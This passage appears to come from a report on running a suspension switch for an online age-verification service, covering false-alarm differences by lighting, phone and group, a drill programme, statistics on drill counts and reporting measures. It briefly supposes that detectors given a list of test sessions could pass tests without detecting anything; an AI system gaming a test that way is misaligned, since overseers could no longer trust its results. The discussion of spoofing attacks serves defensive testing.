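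Cloudflare now plans to release configuration changes in stages. The age-check company should do the same with every change to the trigger rules and the switch's software, and run a suspension after each change. The suspension order itself should be immediate, because staging it would leave some tampered predictions in circulation. The company also shouldn't copy Cloudflare's plan to let traffic through unscored when a configuration file is corrupt. That is sensible for a bot filter, but in an age check it would let in minors.

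### Unequal false alarms

An average false-alarm rate can hide large differences between visitors. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive liveness detectors on pictures of 634 volunteers, taken with three phones. The vendors had set their detectors to flag 1% of genuine users. In office light, with staff guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine flagged fewer than 3% on every phone. That number fell to four when an app took the pictures automatically, as most online checks do, and to one in low light.

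The worst cases depended on the phone as well as the light:

| Detector | Genuine users flagged in office light, worst phone | In low light, iPhone 14 | In low light, Galaxy S22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0% | 66% | 4% |
| E | 0% | 25% | 1% |
| F | 5% | 48% | 50% |
| G | 0% | 1% | 2% |

A buyer who tested detector C in an office would think it perfect. The low-light setting was very dark, at 20 lux or less, so these figures don't apply to an ordinary living room. But some people visit gambling sites in a dark bedroom.

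Howard and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the results. It predicts that a typical detector that flags 1.4% of genuine users in office light will flag 5.4% in low light. If a tenth of the age-check company's visitors sat in the dark and the rest in office light, that tenth would receive 30% of the false alarms. Trying again wouldn't help them much, because the room would still be dark. If the share in the dark rose to half on winter evenings, the overall false-alarm rate would nearly double, and a trigger rule tuned in the afternoon might trip every night.

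The evidence on demographic groups is thinner. In the DHS tests of active liveness checks, people aged 46 and over had about twice the error rate of younger adults. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* covers an earlier step, in which software tries to extract a usable face from a selfie. With uncontrolled selfies, 41 of 48 combinations of software and phone failed less than 1% of the time for every group. Some of the others failed more often for men, people over 60 and people with the darkest skin. These results are encouraging for the better products, but they don't measure false liveness alarms.

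A buyer should ask how both missed attacks and false alarms differ between groups, because a vendor's statement may cover only missed attacks. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, Idemia announced that its product had caught every attack in each gender, race and skin-tone group. A product could achieve that while wrongly refusing one group far more often than another. The article also reports that false alarms were the part of the DHS results that needed improvement. Howard (2022), in a presentation on a draft ISO standard for such comparisons, treats group differences in false negatives and false positives as separate measures.

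If a phone produces many false alarms, it is better to ask the visitor to turn on a light, or to offer another kind of check, than to loosen the threshold for that phone, because attackers would then use it. The trigger rule should compare each burst with the normal rate for the same phone and time of day. To measure differences by age or skin tone, the company needs volunteers, because it shouldn't record its visitors' skin colour. Howard and colleagues paid their volunteers and measured skin tone with a colour meter.

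Small samples give weak evidence about false-alarm rates. If a detector flags none of 200 volunteers from one group, its true false-alarm rate for that group could still be 1.5%. If the true rates for two groups were 0.5% and 1%, the company would need to test about 4,700 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### A programme of drills

The drills should cover both the technology and the people who operate it:

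| Drill | What the company does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Full suspension | Suspends the live model for five minutes | The last answer leaves within 65 seconds, and two people can resume |
| Simulated attack | Has staff use printed photographs, virtual cameras and runs of similar pictures, and loads altered weights onto a test server | Each attack produces the planned response |
| Loss of a sensor | Stops one sensor, and later blinds another that still sends status reports | Someone gets a call, and the model keeps running |
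| Loss of the control network | Disconnects one permit server, then a second | The service survives the first cut and stops within a minute of the second |
| Deliberate triggering | Pays testers to shut down the service as cheaply as they can | The company learns the lowest cost of doing so |

A full drill at 4 a.m. sends about 175 visitors to the substitute check, and one at average traffic sends about 700. The company should still hold some drills at busy times, because the Microsoft defect appeared only under load. Clients need to know that drills will happen but not exactly when, and sharing the time would help anyone who finds the substitute easier to fool.

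A simulated attack on live servers needs a safeguard, because if it succeeds it could create a valid pass for a fake adult. The gateway can keep a secret list of test sessions and discard their results. The detectors must not have access to that list, since they could use it to pass the test without detecting anything.

### How many drills are enough

If the switch fails in a fraction $p$ of suspensions, the chance that $n$ independent drills all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with $n$ clean drills, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

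$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 clean drills, $p$ is about 14%. A switch that fails once in every seven or eight suspensions would still pass all 20 drills about 5% of the time.

| Clean drills | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If the switch fails in one drill, the company needs 473 drills in total, instead of 299, to show a failure rate below 1%. If the company then fixes the fault, it should restart the count from zero, because the earlier drills tested the switch before the repair.

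Running 299 full drills at one a week would take almost six years, and the software would have changed many times by then. If the company instead isolates each of its five servers once a day, it reaches 299 drills in 60 days without turning anyone away. These smaller drills test the permits and the serving software but not the gateway or the approvers, so the company should report them separately.

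The formula also assumes that drills resemble real suspensions. CrowdStrike could have repeated its 12 test cases a thousand times without finding the fault, because none of them used the last field. Cloudflare's switch had worked well on other kinds of rule. Twenty drills that differ in time of day, cause, server and staff may therefore reveal more than 299 identical ones, even though they count for less in the formula.

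To test for false suspensions, the company can run a new trigger rule without connecting it to the switch and count how often it would have suspended the model. If the count is zero after 30 days, the true rate could still be as high as about 36 false suspensions a year. If replaying a year of stored scores and alarm times also produces none, that limit falls to three, provided the next year resembles the past one.

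### What to report

The company should report these measures to its managers and, in less detail, to its clients:

| Measure | How to report it |
|---|---|
| Detection | Share of simulated attacks detected, by type of attack |
| Speed | Time from first hostile request to alarm, to decision and to last answer, with the median and the worst case |
| Leakage | Number of answers released after the decision, including stored ones |
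| Reliability | Drills held and failed, by type, with the highest failure rate still possible |
| False suspensions | Number per year, hours lost and visitors turned away |
| Recovery | Time from the decision to resume until normal service |
| Unequal refusals | False alarms and missed attacks by age, sex, skin tone, phone and lighting, with the number of people tested |
| Ease of triggering | Lowest cost at which testers shut down the service |
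| Coverage | Servers, caches and app versions that the last drill didn't reach |

Clients have good reason to see the figures for reliability, false suspensions and unequal refusals, because their visitors bear the consequences. The company should keep the exact thresholds and the easiest way to trigger the switch to itself, since publishing them would help attackers.
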